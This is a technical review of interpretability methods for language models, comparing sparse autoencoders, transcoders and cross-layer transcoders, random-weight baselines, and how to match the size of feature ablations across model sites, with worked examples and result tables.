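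Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. For comparisons between sites, the probing scores are the most worrying. The gap between the fully trained dictionary and the one with random decoder directions was 0.03, about the same as the standard deviation between seeds. A 0.03 lead for an MLP dictionary over a residual-stream dictionary would therefore be very weak evidence that its features were better measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested only residual-stream SAEs, and the baselines might do better or worse at other sites.

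### Transformers with random weights

Heap et al. randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each dictionary, then used the labels to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the features.

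In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. As a further control, Heap et al. gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token. Labels for the resulting features scored close to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect meaningless features, but it can't show whether the model has learned anything.

A likely reason is that random layers preserve much of the information about which word is present. A feature that is active only on "watermelon" is easy to label, whether or not the model has learned what a watermelon is. Heap et al. measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in random models the features mostly remained active on only one or a few tokens. This measure did distinguish trained models from random ones, as did the stability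 across seeds that Gerasimov and colleagues measured in GPT-2.

By contrast, label scores had earlier distinguished trained from random weights in a one-layer transformer, and Heap et al. also found a larger gap in their smallest models. According to a commenter's summary in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought the particular labelling procedure explained part of it. Even if they are right, anyone who uses a similar procedure to compare sites has the same problem.

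*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine. The title refers to a brain-imaging study from 2009, in which a standard analysis found that parts of a dead salmon's brain responded to photographs of people. For language models, the paper recommends running the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the model and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

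Twenty copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes, with 100 randomised copies in each experiment. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but never significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. A third experiment predicted the location of places from the residual stream of Pythia-160M. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, which fell to about 38% after randomised layers. The last layers of the trained model did significantly better than the randomised layers.

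As the paper points out, these results don't mean that the other layers of BERT lack information about parts of speech. A random network can carry readable information because that information is already in its input. Comparing a trained network with a random one tests whether training added anything. This matters more for the claim that a sublayer computes whether text is French than for the claim that this can be read at a site.

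The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies. This is its answer to researchers who would expect better methods to solve the problem without so much statistics. It also exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to find hypotheses, which seems reasonable for browsing features but not for ranking sites.

Which weights to randomise depends on the question. To test whether the MLP in layer 10 computes whether text is French, a researcher could randomise only that MLP and train a new dictionary on its output. If the new dictionary has an equally good French feature, the information was probably already in the MLP's input, and the original feature is not evidence that the MLP computed it. Randomising the entire model would not isolate the MLP's contribution.

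### Which claims about sites survive

Three dictionaries trained at different sites in GPT-2 Small performed differently on the word-sense test. This doesn't yet show that attention features capture finer meanings, because even an untrained GPT-2 might show the same pattern. Its attention sublayers would still mix in other words from the sentence, while its residual stream would still mostly identify the word itself.

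Rankings of sites by label quality or probing scores are also unreliable without the random controls at each site. Random layers may preserve the identity of the current word better in the residual stream than in attention outputs, so features in the stream could receive better labels without measuring the model's concepts any better.

Random dictionaries don't undermine the finding that attention outputs have low effective rank, because it describes the activations themselves. It would still be worth measuring the rank in a random transformer. The induction feature for "board" at an attention output also has stronger support than most features, because the researchers tested it against a precise rule. A random transformer is unlikely to have such a feature, because induction requires heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word.

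Testing the sites properly would take a lot of computing time but would be feasible. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each dictionary. At that rate, three sites with 20 randomised models each would take 60 dictionaries, or about 720 hours, for a single layer. The test would compare the gap between sites in the trained model with the same gap in the randomised models. If attention features were 0.10 more accurate than MLP features on word senses, and 3 of 100 randomised models showed a gap at least that large, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 randomised models, p would be below 0.05 only if none of them showed such a gap.

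## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders on the same MLP

An SAE and a transcoder for the same MLP have the same target and differ only in their input. Comparing them therefore avoids many complications that arise when comparing dictionaries from different sites, such as differences in vector length and in the number of concepts present.

### Two causes and one output

Suppose v is a direction that makes "Paris" more likely as the next word, and two neurons in an MLP write it. One is active when the input contains both "capital" (x₁) and "France" (x₂). The other is active when the input contains "Eiffel Tower" (x₃). If each input is either 0 or 1, the MLP's output is

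m = [ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃] v

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When only one of the neurons is active, m = v whichever it is. An SAE receives only m, so it must respond identically in both cases, however wide it is. A single feature with direction v is all it needs. A transcoder can have two features with the same decoder direction, one for each neuron.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | MLP writes | SAE feature | Transcoder, "capital" and "France" | Transcoder, "Eiffel Tower" | One merged transcoder feature |
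|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | v | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | v | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | v | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The SAE feature is the right measure of the MLP's output, because its activation is exactly the amount of v in that output. The two transcoder features show that the MLP has two separate routes to "Paris", so they are the right measure of its computation. Although all three features are accurate, each transcoder feature correlates at only about .70 with the SAE feature if each route is active on 2% of tokens and the two are never active together.

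However, a transcoder can also combine the causes into a single feature, such as the one in the last column of the table, with activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 1). If the training texts never mention the Eiffel Tower together with "capital" or "France", this feature gives the correct output on all of them. It is as sparse as the two separate features and takes up one dictionary entry instead of two. It gives the wrong output only on texts like the one in the last row.

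### The case for transcoders

Other researchers had already suggested transcoders when Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explored them in detail in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Dunefsky et al. wanted to describe how an MLP behaves on all inputs. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP activates some SAE feature after it. That result wouldn't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, because the connection runs through many neurons and changes with the input.

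Between two transcoder features, the direct connection is much simpler. With normalisation omitted, an earlier feature contributes

z (d · e′)

to a later feature on the same token, where z is the earlier feature's activation, d is its decoder direction and e′ is the later feature's encoder row. Only z depends on the text. If d · e′ is 0.5, an activation of 4 always contributes 2.

Dunefsky and colleagues used these connections to guess what a GPT-2 Small feature responds to without seeing any text that activated it. The feature was connected to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, so they concluded that it was active on semicolons in citations. They then looked at its top activating examples, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is better evidence for a label than the usual summary of top examples, because they chose the label before seeing them.

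Their direct comparison with SAEs was less informative. Without knowing which dictionary each feature came from, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features in Pythia-410M to be interpretable. The difference is smaller than its standard error. The two dictionaries also had different targets, because the SAE was trained to reconstruct the MLP's input and the transcoder to predict its output.

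Dunefsky et al. (2024) compared transcoders with SAEs trained on the MLP output, measuring sparsity and delta loss, the rise in the model's prediction error when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's. Transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. But they tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, and they acknowledged that the SAEs might have done better than transcoders with other settings.

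### Better labels, mixed results elsewhere

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) made a larger comparison in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, with the same target for every dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs and skip transcoders on MLPs in Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, but trained ordinary transcoders only in Pythia-160M. The skip term can reproduce any linear part of the MLP without using features.

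A language model labelled about 500 features from each dictionary. It then used each label to predict whether a highlighted token in another passage had activated the feature. The label scores below are the percentages of correct predictions, and the loss increase is the delta loss.

| Model, active features per token | Label score: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
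|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 78.4 | – | 89.5 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Both kinds of transcoder had clearly better labels than the SAEs. A second scoring method, based on whether a whole passage contains an activation, gave the same ranking. But the ordinary transcoders had worse loss than the SAEs in both comparisons, so the advantage on loss depends on the skip term.

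The Gemma result probably exaggerates that advantage. In the four layers reported, the SAEs explained only 17–22% of the variance in the MLP output, compared with 67–82% for the skip transcoders. An SAE's input is the vector it has to reconstruct, so such a low figure suggests that training went badly.

The skip term also makes missing features harder to interpret. Suppose an MLP detects a French direction in its input and adds more of that direction to its output. The skip term can reproduce this by itself, so the dictionary may have no French feature even though the MLP writes the French direction on every French text. This helps researchers find the non-linear steps in a computation, but they can't conclude from the missing feature that the MLP writes nothing about French.

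Neither method scored consistently better on the other tests. Sparse probing uses a few features to classify texts by properties such as language or sentiment. The skip transcoders scored higher than the SAEs in 9 of the 16 layers with results for both, but lower in all three Gemma layers, where the SAEs had reconstructed very poorly. Feature absorption, in which a general feature is inactive where a more specific one is active, varied widely between layers. In Llama, the absorption score was 81% for the SAE and 5% for the skip transcoder at layer 0, but 0.1% and 52% at layer 14. Paulo and colleagues call these results noisy.

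Transcoders might get higher label scores because their encoders work on the MLP's input, not because they describe the MLP better. It may be easier to tell which word is present from the MLP's input, and features for particular words are easy to label. Dunefsky and colleagues used the MLP's input for their SAE too and found only a small gap, which fits this explanation. Their result is weak evidence, since they judged only 50 features of each kind by hand. Adding an SAE trained on the MLP's input to the larger comparison would be a simple test.

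A feature's label score is also a poor indicator of how much the feature matters to the model. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) grouped features by label score, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and removed one group at a time. Removing a group had about the same effect on prediction error for nearly all groups, and a larger effect only for two groups with very high scores.

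### A test with known features

None of these studies could check features against the right answer. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, got around this by training a language model whose MLPs are already sparse. It has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active on a token contribute to the output:

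MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Each neuron has a row of V_in, which determines when it is active, and a column of V_out, which it adds to the output. The output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron.

The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Labels for 100 of them predicted activity on new examples with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. One neuron in the middle layer responds to phrases such as "learned a hard lesson" near the end of a story.

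Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer's MLP, each with 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time. For each neuron's true output vector, they found the learned decoder direction with the highest cosine. These cosines averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The normalised reconstruction error was 0.01 for the transcoder and 0.038 for the SAE.

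Psychologists would call this criterion-related evidence because it compares a measure with a known criterion, such as aptitude test scores with later grades. A convincing label can't raise the score, nor can agreement between two dictionaries that share an error.

For comparison, 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would average about 0.24, so the SAE's 0.465 is better than chance. But the averages don't show how well each dictionary recovered individual neurons. If each recovered some neurons perfectly and the rest no better than chance, the transcoder's 0.709 would mean it recovered about 62% of them, and the SAE's 0.465 about 30%. The transcoder would also average 0.709 if it had found a direction about 45 degrees away from every neuron's vector.

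The score also can't detect the merging in the "Paris" example, because the SAE's single feature would have a cosine of 1 with both neurons' output vectors and get a perfect score. The SAE's low score in the Sparse Transformer must therefore have another cause. The SAE may have merged neurons that are often active together. A feature that combines two perpendicular output vectors equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

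### A criterion shaped like a transcoder

The comparison may favor the transcoder over the SAE, because the formula for the model's MLP is nearly the same as that for a TopK transcoder. With 8,192 features and eight active, the transcoder could copy the MLP exactly, so its success might show only that the two have the same form.

Korznikov and colleagues reply with further runs that use different sparsity rules, so the transcoder no longer has the MLP's exact form. BatchTopK limits the number of active features over a batch of tokens instead of on each token. Matryoshka training requires smaller subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct well on their own. They average the results over three seeds.

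| Sparsity rule | Cosine: transcoder | Cosine: SAE | Error: transcoder | Error: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | .709 | .464 | .009 | .036 |
| TopK, 4 active | .661 | .378 | .024 | .068 |
| TopK, 16 active | .720 | .469 | .007 | .025 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | .701 | .411 | .010 | .045 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | .559 | .365 | .036 | .053 |

They also point out that the model satisfies the SAE's assumptions perfectly. Every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, and the SAE's decoder could contain exactly that list.

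This answers the objection that the result depends on an identical sparsity rule. It does not answer the broader version of the objection, because in every run a transcoder feature still detects one direction in the MLP's input and writes one direction to its output, just as the neurons do.

The SAE also has a difficulty that the transcoder avoids. Suppose the eight active neurons contribute equally and their output vectors point in random directions. In 256 dimensions, the output's dot product with an unrelated direction then has a standard deviation of √8/16, or about 0.18. Among more than 8,000 inactive neurons, the largest such dot product would be around 0.67, not far below the 1 expected for an active neuron. If some active neurons contribute less than others, a one-step encoder will easily pick the wrong ones. Part of the gap may therefore come from the SAE's simple encoder rather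 than from a lack of information in the output. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best eight vectors would show how much of the gap the encoder causes.

A feature's encoder row matters at least as much as its decoder direction for claims about what an MLP computed. The transcoder recovered the neurons' input vectors less well than their output vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.564 for the input vectors. That is too low to establish from the transcoder what activates each neuron, though it isn't necessarily a failure, since different input directions can give nearly the same activations on real text.

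The result is good evidence that transcoders recover the parts of a sparse MLP better than SAEs do, but it comes from only one MLP in a tiny model. It is not evidence for or against the validity of dictionaries for attention outputs or the residual stream.

### Neurons in ordinary models

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looks for neurons in transcoders for ordinary models. A transcoder feature counts as a "neuron feature" if its encoder row and decoder direction both closely match those of a single neuron. In Gemma Scope 2 transcoders about two-thirds of the way through the model, neuron features made up 6% of features and 58% of all activations in the 1-billion-parameter model, and 37% of features and 83% of activations in the 27-billion-parameter model. They were much less common in early layers in most of the dictionaries.

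The paper also compares Jacobians, matrices that describe how each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone gave an equally high cosine, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Most of the transcoder's match to the MLP's local behaviour therefore came from features that copied neurons.

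In the paper's comparison at the same layer, 4.8% of SAE features had a match in a second run with a new seed, compared with about 7.8% of transcoder features. Both used TopK, with about 262,000 features and 64 active. The sparsity rule made a bigger difference than the choice between SAE and transcoder. In a separate set of transcoders of the same width, about 28,000 features recurred with TopK and 67,000 with JumpReLU.

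The JumpReLU result also weakens the paper's claim that only neuron features correspond to something stable in the MLP. The JumpReLU dictionary had about 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 of its recurring features didn't match any neuron, and the paper doesn't explain them.

Some features that match no neuron also seem to measure a concept better than any neuron does. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons are active, but each also responds to other things, such as "transparent" or "teddy". A transcoder had features whose top examples contained only "red", and their decoder directions were roughly weighted sums of a few neurons' output vectors. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", the top example for the selected transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons.

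For tracing computations, however, neurons work better than is commonly thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output as the baseline when they should have used the neurons themselves. The output matrix mixes the neurons, so an output coordinate has no special meaning.

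In Llama 3.1 8B, on a task of choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are", circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, which is comparable to SAE features. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error. A matrix comparing SAEs and transcoders should therefore include neurons as a third method, at least in later layers, where transcoders already copy many of them.

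### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder can match an MLP's output while computing it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note from Anthropic, shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each coordinate separately. Trained on varied inputs, a transcoder learned the correct features, two for each coordinate. When Olah repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that activated on p and output p, although the network has no mechanism specific to that input.

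Sparsity favours the memorised solution because it needs only one active feature for p, while the correct solution needs three. For example, a feature with activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and direction p gives exactly the right output for p. If x₁ falls to 0, the correct output is (0, 1, 1, 0, …), but this feature contributes nothing. Measuring the error only on p would not reveal this failure.

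Olah proposes adding a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the toy network this removed the memorised feature, but some other features remained slightly distorted. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the MLP's Jacobian will contain traces of those other things. The low cosine of 0.3 in Gemma therefore doesn't prove that the transcoder is wrong.

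A similar problem appears when the MLP comes from a real model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes training MLPs to imitate a 10,240-neuron MLP from Gemma 3 4B. A copy with 1,280 neurons explained 85% of the variance in the output but matched fewer than 1% of the original neurons. Even a full-width copy matched only 73%. Giving the copy the same form as the original therefore doesn't guarantee that it recovers the original neurons, which somewhat strengthens the Sparse Transformer result.

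Olah points out that this problem affects SAEs less because they are not meant to describe how the MLP works. If an SAE's features are understandable and explain the activations, they are a legitimate description of what those activations contain. Using a transcoder to infer how the MLP works requires stronger evidence. In the "Paris" example, testing the transcoder on texts that mention both "capital" and the Eiffel Tower would expose the merged feature.

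### Features that skip layers

*CLT-Forge* (2026) credits Anthropic with introducing cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also write to the MLP outputs of later layers, in 2025. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k, summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

plus an offset, where a^k contains the activations of the features at layer k. A concept that several layers strengthen in turn then needs only one feature. But the features that predict a given MLP's output may have activated many layers earlier, so they aren't necessarily measures of anything that MLP computed.

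Suppose one MLP converts "Dallas" into "Texas", and a later MLP converts "Texas" and "capital" into "Austin". A cross-layer transcoder could use a single early feature, active on "Dallas" and "capital", that writes "Texas" at the first MLP and "Austin" at the second. The transcoder would reproduce both outputs with one active feature instead of two. If someone changed "Texas" to "California" between the two layers, the real model would write "Sacramento", while the early feature would still write "Austin".

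*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a small Boolean network with a known algorithm, where cross-layer transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The failure is harder to demonstrate in a language model, but Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that map a city to its state, and changing their activity changed the model's answer about the state's capital. A circuit without the city-to-state step would therefore omit something the model uses.

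*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports preliminary evidence from two published cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The less a feature resembled a neuron, the more it wrote to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper interprets this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a neuron writes only to its own layer's output, so a feature that copies one would be expected to write little to later layers. The correlation would therefore probably be negative even if the other features were accurate.

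The behaviour of the whole model also doesn't establish whether the features are right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when a cross-layer transcoder replaces every MLP in a language model, the most likely next token stays the same on only about half of prompts. Researchers usually add correction terms for the prompt they are studying, which makes the match exact whether or not the features are right. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that cross-layer and ordinary transcoders did about equally well as replacements in an image model, even though they divide the computation between layers differently.

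A newer variant also makes sparsity harder to match. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) pools the features of all layers and keeps only the strongest, so the number active at each layer can vary. To compare such a dictionary with an SAE on one MLP, a researcher would have to count all the features that contribute to that MLP's output, including those from earlier layers. Counting only the features active at the MLP's own layer could give a number that is far too low.

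## What happens when features at different sites are changed

Even a transcoder that describes an MLP perfectly doesn't show whether later layers use what the MLP writes. To find out, researchers have to change a feature while the model runs and measure how the output changes. Such experiments can answer three separate questions:

- Necessity: does removing the feature weaken a behaviour?
- Sufficiency: does adding the feature produce the behaviour where it was absent?
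- Consistency: does the same change have the same effect in different contexts?

A change in a group of features can be necessary for most instances of a behaviour but only partly sufficient to produce it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The paper studied 200 transcoder features that push the answer towards "No", many of which become less active during an injection. Returning these features to their normal activations cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%, so most detections depended on the change in these features. Copying their activations from injected runs into runs without an injection raised detection to at most 25.1%, so the change was only partly sufficient. Another 200 features, whose decoder directions most strongly favoured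 "Yes", had almost no effect in either test.

A feature can also seem unnecessary because other features carry the same content. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour known to be tied to it. In the injection study, researchers had to remove about 441,000 weaker features to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. If removing one French feature changes nothing, later layers may still be using information about French from other features.

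Testing whether a feature is sufficient to produce a behavior requires adding its direction where the feature is inactive. Multiplying activations can change only features that are already active, as *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points out. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. When the instruction was to put a bowl on a stove, multiplying one feature by 1.5 made the simulated robot lift the bowl about 0.9 cm higher. The same change didn't increase the lift under an unrelated instruction. The feature could adjust a movement, but there was no evidence that it could produce one.

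### Measuring the effect of one feature

Let x̂ be a dictionary's reconstruction of an activation vector x, f_j the activation of feature j, and d_j its decoder direction. Let φ_c(v) be the model's logits, its scores for every possible next token, when it continues from the vector v in context c. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, define the effect of removing feature j as

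Δ_j(c) = φ_c(x̂ − f_j d_j) − φ_c(x̂)

The baseline run uses the reconstruction x̂ so that it differs from the edited run only in whether it includes the feature. The edited vector differs from the original x by both the feature's contribution and the reconstruction error. If the error has length 3 and the contribution has length 1, most of the effect measured against x could come from the error.

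Another way to isolate the feature is to leave the error in both runs:

φ_c(x − f_j d_j) − φ_c(x)

The two versions can give different results because later layers are non-linear and start from different vectors. The second seems safer for comparing sites. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstructing the residual stream damages predictions more than reconstructing sublayer outputs, and a damaged model may respond differently to losing a feature.

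### Unequal doses

Suppose the residual stream leaving a layer contains 5 units of a direction u that represents French, and the layer's MLP wrote 1 of those units. Suppose also that both dictionaries have a perfect French feature with direction u.

| Intervention | Units removed | Units left in the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Set the stream feature to zero | 5 | 0 |
| Set the MLP feature to zero | 1 | 4 |
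| Multiply the stream feature by 0.8 | 1 | 4 |

The first two interventions both "remove the French feature", but one removes five times as much French as the other. If later layers respond linearly, its effect is five times as large, even though both features measure French equally well.

Matching the doses before running the model is more reliable than dividing each effect by its dose afterwards, because later layers may respond non-linearly. For example, a later neuron with activation ReLU(u-component − 2) might start at 3. Its activation falls by 1 when the MLP feature is set to zero and by 3 when the stream feature is, so the ratio of the effects is 3, while the ratio of the doses is 5.

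With decoder directions of unit length, removing a share r of an activation z changes the stream by r·z. To match the complete removal of the MLP feature, the share to remove from the stream feature is therefore

r = z_MLP / z_stream

Here r is 1/5, which gives the factor of 0.8 in the table. Researchers have to recalculate r for every token, because the MLP may write 1 of 5 units on one token and 3 of 5 on another. They can't calculate r from the stream alone, because the stream contains only the sum.

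*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) proves a related result for edits that depend linearly on the activations. Such an edit, made after the MLP output is added to the residual stream, can imitate an edit to the MLP output only to the extent that the two sites represent similarities between examples in the same way. The paper also reports that in a small Llama model, the MLP output was 40–70% as long as the vector leaving the layer. The MLP's contribution can therefore be large, but this ratio doesn't give its share of any particular feature, because an MLP could write most of what the stream contains about one concept and almost nothing about another.

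The dose must also measure the change that reaches the residual stream. For features of the concatenated head outputs, this depends on the length of W_O d. Gemma 3 normalises sublayer outputs before adding them to the stream, so *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* edited the MLP output after normalisation.

Even with equal doses, the interventions can differ in several ways:

- The decoder directions may differ. In the earlier Paris example, the MLP wrote only France, but removing one unit of the merged stream feature takes away about 0.95 units of Paris and 0.32 of France.
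- The MLP may be erasing the concept, in which case removing the two features changes the stream in opposite directions.
- The features may be active on different tokens. If the stream feature is inactive where the MLP feature is active, no rescaling can match the dose.

Setting the stream feature to zero tests whether later layers depend on French information from any source. The matched intervention tests how those layers respond to losing as much French information as this MLP wrote. A comparison of sites should report both results.

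Common ways of choosing a steering strength don't make effects comparable across sites. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scaled the strength to each feature's usual activation, which is sensible within one dictionary. Across sites, this would push harder on features with larger activations, which will often be those in the residual stream. The paper also used the smallest overall strength that shifted probabilities by at least 0.02 on average. Doing this separately at each site would make the effects similar by design, so their sizes could not be compared.

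### A direct comparison in a robot policy

Jin and colleagues compared two sites in layer 31 of OpenVLA, a robot policy that outputs movements as tokens. This was the last layer where they tested dictionaries. At each site, they ranked features by how closely each feature's activity followed events such as grasping an object. They then set the top five to zero, one at a time, while the policy performed simulated tasks.

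| Site | Success with one feature at zero | Success with the reconstruction alone |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 0.752 ± 0.060 | 0.83 ± 0.17 |
| Residual stream | 0.516 ± 0.272 | 0.67 ± 0.25 |

The baseline for both sites is the unmodified policy, not the last column, because the feature edits kept the reconstruction error. The gap of 0.236 between the sites is therefore also the gap between their drops in success.

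The spread of ±0.272 is across only five features. The standard error of the gap is

√[(0.060² + 0.272²)/5] ≈ 0.125

so the gap is a little less than twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with so few features. The top five at one site also needn't measure the same things as the top five at the other.

The gap could be due entirely to how much each intervention removes. Removing a feature from the MLP output removes only what the last MLP wrote, while removing one from the stream removes what all the layers up to that point have contributed. Other results for the same layer suggest that the amount matters. Across four groups of tasks, setting top stream features to zero lowered average success from 68.0% to 48.8%. In a separate experiment with other dictionaries and a subset of the tasks, reducing the best feature by 40% left success at 72.5%, compared with 72.0% for the unmodified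 policy.

That separate experiment also shows how to match the size of edits. Jin and colleagues calculated how far the feature edit would move the activation at each step, then moved it the same distance in other directions. In the movement-generating part of a second policy, π0.5, the SAE edit lowered success from 99% to 77%, while an edit of the same size in a random direction lowered it to 89%. Almost half the drop could therefore come from the size of the change. They didn't use this control to compare the MLP output with the residual stream.

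The duration of an intervention also affects task success. In the same part of π0.5, average success was 83.9% when the researchers suppressed a feature for the last 10 steps of a task, 71.1% for the last 30 steps, and 16.7% for the whole task. If stream features stay active longer than MLP features, matching the dose at each step would still give the stream a larger total dose.

### Layer depth and dictionary family

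Depth and training method can also change an ablation's effect, even when the site stays the same. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied residual-stream features that were each linked to one word or word form. They removed each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the logit for its token. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one set of dictionaries, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed control features with similar activations.

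This is a narrow test of necessity. A "red" feature is mostly active on the word "red", where the model is predicting the next word. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether removing the feature makes a second "red" less likely. A feature that helps the model predict "wine" after "red" could fail this test.

Ablating features lowered the logit more in later layers. With Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the average fall was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. Early ablations caused 4–16 times more total disruption in the layers that followed than late ablations did. Much of this difference could arise because an ablation in the first quarter of a 26-layer model has about nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter.

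Cho and colleagues also found large differences between families of dictionaries. They counted a token as recovered after an ablation if its rank in a readout at the same layer was at most about twice its rank before. Tokens recovered for 96–98% of features in Llama Scope and 62–71% in Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2. They describe this as a difference between families on the same base model. However, their full-depth tests used Llama Scope only on Llama-based models and Gemma Scope only on Gemma models, so the difference could come from the models.

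The comparison within Gemma 3 1B is more convincing. Ablations had significant effects in 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK dictionaries. The model and site were the same, so the difference is method variance in a causal test. The sparsity rule doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a controlled comparison in one layer of Gemma 2 2B found the opposite pattern, with larger effects for JumpReLU features than for TopK features. Any comparison of sites should therefore use dictionaries from the same training recipe, and preferably repeat the test with a second recipe.

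### Whether effects are consistent

Removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of its decoder direction, but later layers can turn this into different changes in the output depending on the context. Hoang and colleagues measured the effect Δ_j(c) in up to 64 contexts for each feature, scaled every effect to length 1, and averaged the cosines between all pairs. An average near 1 means that removing the feature changes the logits in nearly the same direction in every context. They also checked whether the effects lay within the span of a few shared directions.

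The experiments used three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One group of features came from a method for changing which country the model associates with a city, for example from France to Japan, without changing the city's other attributes. Each feature in the other group was active on at least 90% of the examples in at least one of four tasks: copying words, classifying lists of words, applying made-up rules and translating. The table counts a feature once for each task in which it met this threshold.

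| Group and dictionary | Features tested | One stable direction | A few shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| Country facts, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Country facts, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |
| Four tasks, all dictionaries | 239 | 3 | 1.3% |

Factual and task features rarely had one stable output direction. Factual features more often had effects confined to a few directions, while nearly all the task features had scattered effects or fitted no pattern.

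The two selection methods may explain part of this difference. A feature that is active on 90% of a task's examples could respond to something as general as the prompt's format. The method for factual features selected 12,900 from the ReLU dictionary, about a fifth of the total, so many of them probably have little to do with countries. About 45% of all selected factual features also had too few usable contexts for the analysis.

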